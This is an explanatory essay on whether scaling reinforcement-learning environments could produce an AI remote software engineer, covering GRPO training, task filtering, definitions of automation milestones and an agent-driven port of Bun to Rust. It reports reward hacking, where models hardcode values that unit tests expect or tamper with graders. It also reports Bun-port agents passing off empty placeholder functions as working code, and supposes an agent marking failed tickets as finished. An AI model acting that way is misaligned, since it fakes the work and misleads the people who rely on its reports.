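# Could Scaling Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Environments Produce a Remote Software Engineer?

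## How coding agents are trained in environments

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software tools. It repeatedly reads files, runs commands, edits code and takes in the results until it submits its work. AI companies train the model first on text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises programming tasks in a simulated workplace called an environment. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

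Some researchers and companies expect that this method, given enough good environments, will produce an AI that does the whole job of a remote software engineer, but others doubt it. Much of the dispute is about how the training works, especially what a model can learn from a score.

### From text to practice

The first stage is pretraining, in which training software adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text and code. This gives the model broad knowledge of programming languages but very little practice at taking actions. Pretraining text usually contains almost no agent interactions, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which sets out an open recipe for coding models. People who publish code rarely include every command they typed while writing it.

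Developers of recent coding models therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model still mostly predicts tokens, but on material closer to software engineering work. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team used about 600 billion tokens of code grouped by repository (all the files in a project) to teach its model how files depend on each other. The team also used pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, and a smaller amount of synthetic data, including recordings of agents at work.

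The second step is fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in recordings of successful work. The recordings can come from a stronger model or from the model's own occasional successes. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used the model's own successes. Their starting model solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and its main problem was incorrectly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, about 9% of the total. One round of fine-tuning on those attempts raised its score to about 20%.

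The third stage, reinforcement learning, needs environments most. The model makes new attempts at tasks and learns from both its failures and its successes. In the same experiment, this stage raised the score from about 20% to 39%. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes the same order: more pretraining on code, a short fine-tuning phase, then reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks.

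The two later stages need different data. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, report that a single good recording is enough for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task that differ in score.

### A bug fix, taken apart

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as files, running programs or a simulated website. A task is a prompt plus a grader, which is whatever scores the attempt. People in the field use both words loosely. An imitation spreadsheet program may be used for hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

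Golubev and colleagues give a complete example from DeepChem, an open-source chemistry library. The environment is a copy of the DeepChem repository at a fixed commit, a snapshot of the code from before its developers fixed a particular bug. The prompt is the bug report. A user had replaced part of a dataset, but the program still returned the old size. In the user's example, removing one row out of ten should give a size of 9 but gives 10. The user wrote that "the fix is probably a simple one," and the developers fixed the bug by adding a single line to one file.

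That repair came with a new test, which builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the program now reports nine. The test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it can serve as the grader. Such tests go in a list called FAIL_TO_PASS. A second list, PASS_TO_PASS, holds tests that passed before the model changed the code and must still pass afterwards, which guards against fixing one function by breaking another. The second list is empty for the DeepChem task, so a patch that corrected the reported size but broke something else could still get full credit.

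The score is 1 if the final code passes every listed test and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the end result. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) likewise defines a task as a description, a runnable repository, and a set of validation tests. The team deletes the project's version history from each environment because it could reveal the reference solution. Copying that solution would be one form of reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work.

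After receiving the prompt, the model makes one complete attempt at the task, called a rollout, which is then scored. The model cannot access files directly, so software called the harness passes its commands to the environment and returns the output. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, the harness offers ordinary shell commands plus a few special ones for opening, searching and editing files, and one for submitting. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and exactly one command, then waits for the output.

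In a short demonstration from the same paper, an agent receives a complaint about a script that should print the first ten prime numbers but has a bug somewhere. The agent creates a file, pastes the script into it and runs it. The output includes 4, 6, 8 and 9, so the agent works out that the loop stops one divisor too early. It edits the fourth line, runs the script again, gets the right primes and submits. This takes six turns, and the last three depend on what the agent learned in the third, when it ran the broken script.

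Real repositories are far too large for the model to take in all at once. It has only the bug report and the output of its own commands, so much of the skill is deciding where to look. Golubev and colleagues describe this as a partially observable decision process, in which the model cannot see the full state of the environment and chooses each action from the history of earlier actions and replies. They allowed 40 turns per rollout at first and 80 later. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which builds environments from real repositories, set the limit at 200.

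The choice of harness also matters, because a model can come to rely on one set of tools. Cursor trains Composer 2 in the same harness that its customers use, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a training framework, similarly lets the harness that the finished agent will run in control the rollout. The KwaiKAT Team instead varies tool names, output formats and prompts during training, so that the model cannot rely on any particular arrangement.

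### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Much early reinforcement learning on language models used mathematics problems, which have no turns in this sense. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, capped each answer at 1,024 tokens and scored it. The model may reason at length, but it gets no feedback on its steps before it answers. Training on code can work the same way. Golubev and colleagues point to an earlier system, SWE-RL, in which the model writes its whole patch in one pass.

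In multi-turn training, the model receives replies between its outputs, but "multi-turn" can mean two rather different things. One is a long exchange with tools, as in the prime-number example. The other is a long exchange with people, who answer questions, change their minds and object to the result. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses the first meaning when it contrasts single-turn reasoning with training in interactive environments where the model must plan, act and adapt to feedback. Even this meaning is not settled. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, complain that some work uses "multi-turn" for single questions with a tool attached.

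A model can get extensive practice using tools over many turns without any practice talking with users. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, the system prompt instructs the agent not to ask questions, because only an automated system receives its messages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model, trained with NVIDIA's tools and data, that gets both kinds of practice at separate stages. Its reinforcement learning on software tasks allows up to 200 turns with tools. Its fine-tuning includes about 700,000 synthetic dialogues in which one copy of a model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing interest in environments that include exchanges with users. An engineer's job involves both tool use and conversation, so success at long tool-use tasks is not direct evidence of how well a model would work with colleagues.

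### How a score changes the model

A score of 1 or 0 is not enough to determine how strongly to change the model. A pass on a task the model nearly always fails should change it more than a pass on a task it nearly always passes. The training method therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate the baseline. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute because the baseline is the model's average score over many attempts at the same task.

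For attempt *i* with reward rᵢ, in a group with mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The update then makes tokens from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Only tokens the model wrote count towards the update; Wang and Ammanabrolu mask out the environment's replies. GRPO in its usual form gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *EvoTrainer* (2026) explains for software tasks, so wasted commands in a successful attempt are reinforced as much as the decisive one. This can hurt training over hundreds of turns, which is the problem of credit assignment.

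*Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses groups of 64 rollouts for software tasks. If each rollout scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and two of the 64 pass, the mean is 2/64, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.031 × 0.969, about 0.174. Each success then gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.031) / 0.174, about +5.6, and each failure gets (0 − 0.031) / 0.174, about −0.18.

| Passes out of 64 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
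|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.174 | +5.6 | −0.18 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 62 | 0.969 | 0.174 | +0.18 | −5.6 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rare successes therefore have a large effect on training, which helps if they are genuine and hurts if they are flukes. When two of 64 attempts pass, nearly all of the group's training signal depends on those two. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the signal from such groups as sparse and noisy. The influence of rare successes is also a reason to be strict about tests that pass on some runs and fail on others. Golubev and colleagues checked for such tests over 50 repeated runs and removed the tasks that had them.

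Some developers drop the division by σ. Cursor did so for Composer 2, whose reward also covers qualities such as coding style and length. If all 64 attempts are correct and half lose 0.01 for being wordy, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the formula with the division gives +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed. *SWE-Master* (2026) also omits the division, to keep differences in task difficulty from biasing the updates, and compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. GRPO is common for this kind of training but far from universal. The KwaiKAT Team, for example, uses a form of PPO with its second model.

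### Why a task must sometimes fail and sometimes succeed

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for anyone building environments. When all 64 attempts fail or all 64 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, the model does not change, and the computing time spent on the group is wasted. One failed attempt may have found the faulty line and botched the repair while another never opened the right file, but pass/fail scoring treats them as equal, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

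(Extra terms in the reward can blur this. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with every turn past the tenth. By their formula, a group of failures of unequal length would still produce advantages, and those would favour failing quickly.)

This often happens with hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts contains no success about 53% of the time. At a 0.1% success rate, that rises to about 94%. One remedy is to keep sampling until the group contains both a pass and a failure, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply as the success rate falls. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 for a success rate *p*, which is 3 attempts at 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Consistent with this, Barber and Denain's interviewees have a rule of thumb that the pass rate should be at least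 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

Most developers filter tasks by pass rate. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, samples more tasks than it needs and discards those on which every attempt got the same result. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* ran 16 trial attempts per task before training, then removed every task the model solved all 16 times and a random 90% of those it never solved. Keeping some unsolved tasks makes sense because the model may be able to solve them after more training. But an unsolved task may also be impossible because of a broken test or a missing requirement, and repeated failures don't distinguish the two cases. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would trust a task with a 0% pass rate only after a person had solved it blind.

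The KwaiKAT Team gives the model hints on previously unsolved tasks, telling it what to inspect without revealing the solution. This raises the pass rate on those tasks to roughly 20%. The team then regenerates the successful attempts without the hints and trains the model on them as demonstrations.

Tasks can also become too easy to be useful as a model improves. In the *DAPO* experiments, the number of prompts that the model always answered correctly grew steadily during training, and one person told Barber and Denain that a task might be ready to discard at a pass rate of around 70%. A collection of environments that suits one model will therefore be partly useless for training a better one, which requires harder tasks.

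## What would count as a remote software engineer

An AI counts as a remote software engineer if it can take over an existing engineering job and do every part of it that a person can do through a computer, with no more supervision than a competent employee gets. Agents have already met several lower standards that are easy to mistake for this one. The definition also matters for predictions. Ajeya Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

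### What the job includes

The model received the DeepChem repair as a fully defined task, with a description of the fault and a test of the fix. Engineers do plenty of work like this, but they also do much of what comes before and after it. They find out what a customer or colleague needs, often from someone who can't describe it precisely, and choose a design. After the coding, they review each other's changes, release the software, monitor it and repair it when it fails. They coordinate with colleagues throughout.

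Remote software engineers also have to remember a codebase over months. Someone who added an odd-looking check to the payment code in March should know in September why it must not be deleted. They also have to know when to ask questions, because an agent that never asks will sometimes build the wrong thing, but asking every ten minutes would save its manager very little time. A definition of "powerful AI" in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* includes this skill. It describes a system that works alone for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary".

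In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) identify some duties that are especially hard to grade automatically: following open-ended instructions from customers who have no full specification in mind, writing code that others can maintain, and avoiding "trapdoor decisions", which are hard to undo later. Their company, Mechanize, builds reinforcement learning environments for AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in the case for scaling them, but it still describes a demanding job. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*, the company adds long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordination with others, and changing priorities after interruptions.

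### Achievements that fall short

An AI can write most of a company's code without doing most of its engineering. Erdil and colleagues compare coding agents to compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Compilers now generate nearly all machine code, but software engineering jobs did not disappear. Libraries have also reduced the code that developers write by hand. In 2000, a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls required a lot of custom JavaScript; by 2025, it took a few lines with a library. Employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years. Erdil and colleagues expect engineers to spend less time writing code and more on deciding what an application should do, planning features, testing and coordinating teams.

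Unlike a compiler, which only translates code, a coding agent can also plan features and write tests, so it can do some of the work that engineers move to. Still, the history of compilers shows that the share of code a machine writes is a poor measure of how much of the job it does.

An agent that reliably resolves well-specified tickets (written requests for a particular fix or feature) is closer to being a remote software engineer, but it still depends on whoever writes the tickets. Similarly, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But he would still be the one deciding what those tasks are.

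Agents can also finish very large projects under supervision. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes running agents on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He estimated that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. He spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities, push them to continue when they treated the work as finished, and tell them to clean up their code. The resulting code was buggy and low quality. He thinks the agents did so well because they could write tests and keep improving their work against them, so they could usually recover from bad decisions.

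Raising engineers' output is different again. Suppose coding takes 40% of an engineer's week and an agent cuts that to nothing. The other 60% still takes as long as before, so the engineer can do at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work of the same mix. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, modelled a similar effect for researchers at Anthropic, whose code output had risen eightfold. METR calculates that if code and other work cannot easily replace each other, agents must have made coding at least 23 times faster, but the researchers' overall productivity would have risen by a factor of only 2.75.

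Job losses would not prove that an AI can do the job either, because a company whose engineers become twice as productive might dismiss half of them and still need a person in every remaining position. Cotra gives the example of farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but by 100% if there were no farmers to run them.

### Where to set the bar

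An agent has to perform all of the job's duties to count as a remote software engineer, because any duty it leaves out can keep a person in the job. If it does everything except operations, someone else must be ready to repair the software at night and understand the code well enough to do so.

The reliability requirement is harder to state, because an average success rate counts a misspelt label and a deleted database as equal failures. A better standard is that the AI completes about as much of its work as a competent employee would and makes serious mistakes no more often. The length of task an agent can handle also depends heavily on the success rate required. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that agents could succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, but he thought the tasks they could complete 90% of the time were much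 shorter.

Supervision should also be judged against what human employees get. They get goals, feedback and answers to questions, and an AI may have these too. But it should not need someone to read its output all day in case it goes wrong. It also should not need someone to split its job into small assignments, unless an employee in the same position would get that help.

Whether anyone would hire the AI depends on its cost, which should include computing, preparation and the time of the people who oversee it. A reasonable limit is what the employee costs. If an AI did the whole job at ten times that price, the training would still have worked, so capability and cost are worth recording separately.

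Finally, the AI has to keep the job long enough to deal with the consequences of its own decisions. A careless design can look fine for weeks and then slow down every later change. A year seems a sensible minimum, since it includes several releases, some changes of plan and probably a few emergencies.

### Published definitions

Erdil and colleagues set the strictest standard. They define full automation as the point at which technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. They say this will require a "drop-in remote worker" that can fully and flexibly substitute for people in remote jobs, taking on nearly every responsibility a person could handle at a computer.

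They therefore claim that AI may automate software engineering both earlier and later than most other office jobs. Agents take over some of its tasks early, engineers move to the remaining tasks, and the last of those may be automated only after AI has taken over a large share of other office work. Whether software engineering is automated that late depends heavily on the definition used. If the test is whether an AI can do almost anything at a computer, software engineering can hardly be automated much before other remote jobs. If the test is whether an AI can do the present duties of an existing engineering job, it could be automated much sooner, even if former engineers then find new work as product managers. Fixing the duties in advance also keeps the test from changing every time agents improve.

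AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a group that forecasts AI progress, fixes them with a milestone called the "automated coder", which replaces the entire coding staff of a company building advanced AI. If the system existed today and used 5% of the company's computing power, the company's coding would have to go as fast with only the AI as with only the human coders. An earlier milestone from some of the same forecasters, the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was far more demanding. It required 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

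A company could have an automated coder and still want its engineers. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project describes the automated coder milestone as the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Cotra calls this parity, and points out that people may still be better at many important subtasks when it arrives. A huge number of fast agents could make up for weak judgment. The milestone also leaves out the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, which the forecasters call research taste. Still, reaching it would require much more than making engineers somewhat faster. One of the forecasters gave rough personal estimates of the speedup from AI assistance, about 2 times at present and about 20 times at the milestone.

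OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a much lower standard. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached this goal by its own measurements (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defines the intern as working on clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

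OpenAI also counts 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly reads this as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI's breakdown of research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating supports that reading, because high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

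| | Duties | Reliability | Supervision | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | Nearly everything a person can do at a computer | No figure | Full substitute for a person | No limit | No figure |
| Automated coder | All coding at an AI company | Same pace as its human coders without AI | No human coders | 5% of the company's computing power | No figure |
| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks | No figure | Human direction | No limit | Includes tasks of a few days |
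| Remote software engineer | All computer-based duties of an existing job | Serious mistakes no more often than a competent employee | What a competent employee gets | What the employee costs | At least a year |

### The Bun port

Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

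Bun kept having memory bugs. Zig programmers have to free most memory themselves, and they sometimes forget to or do it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought rewriting it by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. He says the team would never have done it by hand.

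Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner decided that they would translate everything at once and that the Rust would follow the Zig as closely as possible, leaving improvements for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Another group of agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read over the results and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

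The work ran through about 50 workflows, programmed loops that assign tasks to agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and wrote around 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of that code worked yet.

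Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work with version-control commands, so Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared. He asked for code that would compile, and agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

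Bun's existing tests were a very good grader. They contained over a million individual checks, and because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version too. In the first full run on the test servers, 972 test files failed; two days later, 23 did. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that none had been skipped, tried the program himself and merged the new code, 11 days after the start. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 for each engineer-year that he thinks it replaced, not counting his own time.

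The team later found and fixed 19 regressions (things the port had broken). One came from a line that looked the same in both languages. In Zig it always ran, but Rust removed it from the released version of the program. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the port since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the tool.

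Sumner decided that the project was worth doing, chose the strategy, watched the agents for most of the 11 days, had their instructions changed when they went wrong, and took responsibility for the merge. The agents did the coding and most of the detailed review, though he read a lot of the code himself. There were almost no requirements to work out, because the old program and its tests already defined what the new one had to do. Greenblatt's agents were also especially good at replacing existing software.

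Sumner had to supervise the agents more closely than a manager supervises experienced engineers, though the hours may have been similar. A manager who spends an hour a week with each of three engineers spends about 156 hours a year. If Sumner watched the agents for twelve hours a day, he spent 132 hours on the same amount of work. But a manager can usually trust three experienced engineers not to wreck each other's files or pass off empty functions as finished work, and Sumner had to catch both. The port was an extraordinary example of a long project under expert supervision, but it was too short to test whether the agents could look after Bun for a year.

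### A costly agent and a narrow one

An agent's reliability has to be judged relative to how much work it does. An agent might close 95% of its tickets, a rate many engineers would envy, but cause a serious outage every quarter. If it does the work of one person, the outages probably disqualify it, because few employers would keep an engineer who caused four a year. If it does the work of fifty engineers who together would have caused one outage a quarter, it meets the reliability standard. A company that ran 100 copies, each causing an outage every quarter, would have more than one outage a day.

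It also matters what the agent does with the other 5% of tickets. A good employee would return them with an explanation of what went wrong. If the agent marks them as finished instead, a person has to check every ticket to find the faults.

An agent might do every duty well, but only in codebases it was trained on. It could fill an engineer's job at a company whose code was in its training, at least until the code changed too much. But it would have automated particular jobs rather than the occupation, because it could not join a new company, read unfamiliar code, ask colleagues about it and become useful within a few months, as an experienced engineer does.

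How much this matters depends on the cost of preparing the agent for each new employer. AI Futures Project's broader milestone, an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, allows three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. That would be far too generous for a single engineering job. If a company must build hundreds of graded tasks from its own code and retrain a model before the agent can start, any comparison with a new employee, who needs a laptop and help from colleagues, should include that cost.

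## The argument for scaling environments and its premises

Current training tends to produce narrow agents. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it practises and that the skill does not spread far beyond them. But they call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". If they are right, AI companies already have the method they need and lack only the environments.

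### The Mechanize essay

Erdil and colleagues begin by observing that in May 2025, AI models did better than most engineers at narrow coding tasks and had trained on more data than a person sees in a lifetime, yet coding agents still needed close supervision. Some sceptics take this as a sign that deep learning is the wrong approach. Erdil and colleagues agree that its learning algorithms are much less efficient than a human brain. But they doubt that hand-designed improvements will help much, because the best methods in AI have come from applying enormous computing power to search and learning. Their main example is pretraining. Nobody programmed language models to pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but models trained on enough text became able to do it.

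Internet text was free, and there was enough of it to teach models language, but not enough to make them reliable agents. The essay compares this to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power. It argues that software engineering was in the same position in 2025.

Their plan keeps the usual order, with demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but the demonstrations come from professionals and the environments are much closer to a real workplace. They compare the environments of 2025 to learning the job with no internet access, no way to search Slack messages, and no way to work with more than two people at once. They expect richer and more varied environments to make training favour general skills over narrow ones. This is plausible, because a trick that exploits one repository's layout won't work in the next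 thousand, while reading error messages carefully helps in nearly all of them. They predict that models will eventually learn from their successes and failures in real jobs, without custom graders.

The essay reports no experiment in which more variety produced more general agents. Its diagnosis is a hypothesis supported mainly by an analogy, and it comes from a company that sells environments.

### What two Anthropic researchers claimed

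The same month, two Anthropic researchers made a broader claim in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a podcast interview with Patel. Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling reinforcement learning, said that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided companies have enough of the right kinds of data. He meant that this would hold even if algorithms stopped improving, which he did not expect. Trenton Bricken, who studied the internal workings of models, thought automating this work would be worthwhile even if someone had to feed the model every task by hand, and that people should therefore expect white-collar jobs to be automated within five years. Douglas also called a "drop-in white collar worker" almost certain within five years and very likely within two, or by May 2027.

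Douglas's evidence was that reinforcement learning had finally produced expert-level performance in language models wherever they had a good feedback loop. He said the evidence was conclusive only for mathematics and competitive programming. He saw no structural reason why the method wouldn't work in other fields, because DeepMind's earlier systems had learned to play Go and chess better than any person from a clear win-or-lose signal. But an engineering job, unlike a game of Go, has no perfect grader and is much harder to repeat.

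He also predicted that within a year, agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. That prediction was too cautious for work that is easy to check, judging by the large projects Greenblatt's agents worked on in early 2026.

When Patel challenged the claim about white-collar work, Douglas argued that long tasks can be easier to score than short ones. It may be hard to say whether one line of code is good, but easy to see whether a finished website works, stays up and pleases its users. Once models can finish such tasks, companies can train them on the results. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody can grade each step, though a single score for weeks of work makes credit assignment harder.

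Douglas added that if companies could pretrain on a recording of every screen in America, they could probably set very different reinforcement learning tasks. So "the right kinds of data" may include data that nobody has. The condition also makes the claim hard to refute, because someone can always say that a failed agent's environments were not good enough, but the claim's parts are easier to test.

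### Four premises

The learning premise is that training still works when a task takes hundreds or thousands of turns and the score comes at the end. If this is false, more environments will produce agents that do short assignments very well but still need a person to divide a three-month database migration into pieces.

The grading premise is that a program, model or person can score everything important in the job accurately enough to train on. If graders can check that a payment system works, but not that another engineer could safely change it next year, training rewards working code even when the design is messy. More training could make the design worse, because the model may sacrifice qualities the graders can't check to score better on those they can.

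The supply premise is that developers can make enough good environments. If they can't, agents might become excellent at fixing bugs in open-source projects, where material for building environments is plentiful, but stay mediocre at running a live service, where most of the material is inside companies.

The transfer premise is that skills learned in simulated environments carry over to real jobs. If it is false, an agent could do well in ten thousand simulated companies and still struggle in its first real one, where nobody has documented the build system and the manager answers only half of its questions.

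If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 41%. They are not independent, because the more widely skill transfers, the fewer environments developers need and the more they can leave out duties they cannot grade. If it transfers poorly, they need to build and grade something for almost every duty. The learning premise is harder to do without, although Bricken suggested a partial substitute. He expects models that are good at the basics to practise the hard parts of a long task separately, as people do.

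### Coverage and generalisation

Scaling environments could produce a remote software engineer in two ways. One is coverage, which means training the model on nearly every duty of the job. The other is generalisation, which means training it on enough variety that it can also do duties it never practised.

Bricken's remark about feeding in every task describes coverage, and so does an exchange about taxes. Patel asked whether a model could reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, including searching his inbox for receipts and deciding which were business expenses. Douglas had already guessed that one person-month of effort would solve the problem. He answered that a model could do it if someone at a lab cared enough to do some reinforcement learning on the tax code. Patel took this to mean that models still wouldn't be able to do things nobody had explicitly trained them to do.

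For software engineering, coverage would require simulated outages, code reviews, migrations, customer interviews and many other tasks, each with its own grader, so it depends heavily on the grading and supply premises. It needs less transfer, but still some, because the employer's code will differ from the practice code. Rare duties are also a problem. If training covers 98% of an engineer's 20 weekly assignments, an unfamiliar one arrives about every two and a half weeks. The agent then has to recognise that the assignment is beyond its ability, and that skill also needs training.

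Erdil and colleagues are betting on generalisation, so their argument depends mostly on the transfer premise and can tolerate some gaps in grading. An agent might learn to handle an angry customer tactfully from pretraining and from practice at similar conversations, even if nobody can score its tact. Douglas and Bricken gave one reason to expect larger models to generalise better. Anthropic's research had found that small models represent the same idea separately in different languages, while larger models share more of the representation. This is encouraging, but it concerns concepts in text, and an agent's habits over a long project may not generalise in the same way.

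Supporters can easily switch between the two routes without noticing, answering the objection that skills transfer poorly by saying that companies will train every duty, and the objection that nobody can build or grade environments for every duty by saying that skills will transfer. Either reply could be right, but a person who uses both should say which duties they expect companies to train directly and which they expect models to learn through transfer. The most believable plan probably mixes the two, with direct training for common duties and generalisation for the rest. Patel's objection, that people learn jobs by doing them while models need a custom environment for each skill, applies mainly to the coverage route.

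### Possible, affordable and soon

Douglas and Bricken made three claims that need different evidence: that current methods could automate white-collar work, that doing so would be worth the money, and that it would happen within five years.

If the four premises hold at some scale, the project is possible, whatever it costs. To show that it is also affordable, Douglas compared the cost of the data with the salaries paid for all white-collar work and concluded that the data was trivially worth paying for, but this comparison overstates the profit. A company that trains such an AI will not collect all those salaries, because competitors will sell similar agents and push down the price. It also has to pay for running the agents and for new environments when tools change.

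The return on covering a job also depends on how many people do it. Suppose coverage costs $10 billion and each AI worker saves an employer $50,000 a year after running costs. In an occupation with a million positions, employers would save $50 billion a year, enough to recover the investment in a few months. In a specialised occupation with 2,000 positions, they would save $100 million a year, and recovering the investment would take a century. Software engineering is common enough to be one of the best cases for coverage, but its rarer specialities may not be.

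Even an affordable project can be slow. If each attempt at a task takes a week and the model needs 20 rounds of attempts, with an update after each round, training takes 20 weeks no matter how many attempts run in parallel. Douglas made a similar point about biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow, although he thought companies could run enough attempts in parallel for many kinds of work.

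An AI software engineer could also arrive soon without vindicating the argument, if researchers invent a better learning algorithm first.

### GPT-4 and the text of 1980

The best short argument for scaling environments is a comparison with 1980. A researcher who trained a language model on the text available then would have got poor results and might well have blamed the algorithm, when the real problem was a shortage of text. Someone who blames the algorithm for a clumsy agent today could likewise be overlooking a shortage of training environments.

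But people had already written the text on the internet for their own reasons when AI companies collected it, and there is no comparable stock of finished environments. Public code repositories come closest, and developers already convert them into tasks, but a repository does not include the meetings, customers and outages that were part of the work. Companies would have to build the environments for much of the job themselves.

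A model also learns more dependably from a token of text than from a rollout. Bricken explained to Patel that a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token, even when it gave the right one a probability of only 1%, whereas an outcome reward is one number for a whole rollout. However, Douglas pointed out that language models can already do some of the tasks when reinforcement learning begins, while older reinforcement learning systems spent a long time at the start making no visible progress.

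Models can also cheat in reinforcement learning environments by tampering with the grader. They can't do this when predicting the next word in a document, because they are scored against what the author wrote. Douglas acknowledged that models sometimes find out what a unit test expects and write that value directly into their code. A larger collection of environments with the same flaw would teach this habit more thoroughly.

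The analogy also doesn't show which route would work. GPT-4 could discuss an enormous range of subjects, but its training text covered an enormous range too, so some of what looks like generalisation in language models may be very wide coverage. If agents need coverage that wide, the 1980 analogy suggests that environments are even scarcer than Erdil and colleagues suggest.

### Whether better environments would speed up progress

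Greenblatt accepts that environments matter but doubts that better ones will cause a sudden jump in progress. In a September 2025 post for Redwood Research, he addressed the argument that AI companies had scaled up reinforcement learning compute with poor environments, so progress would leap ahead once they had good ones. He thought better environments had probably already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. In his view, the trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, most of which seem enormous to the people working on them, and progress would have slowed without a steady supply of them. He could think of only about two advances in the previous 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at large scale and, perhaps, large-scale pretraining.

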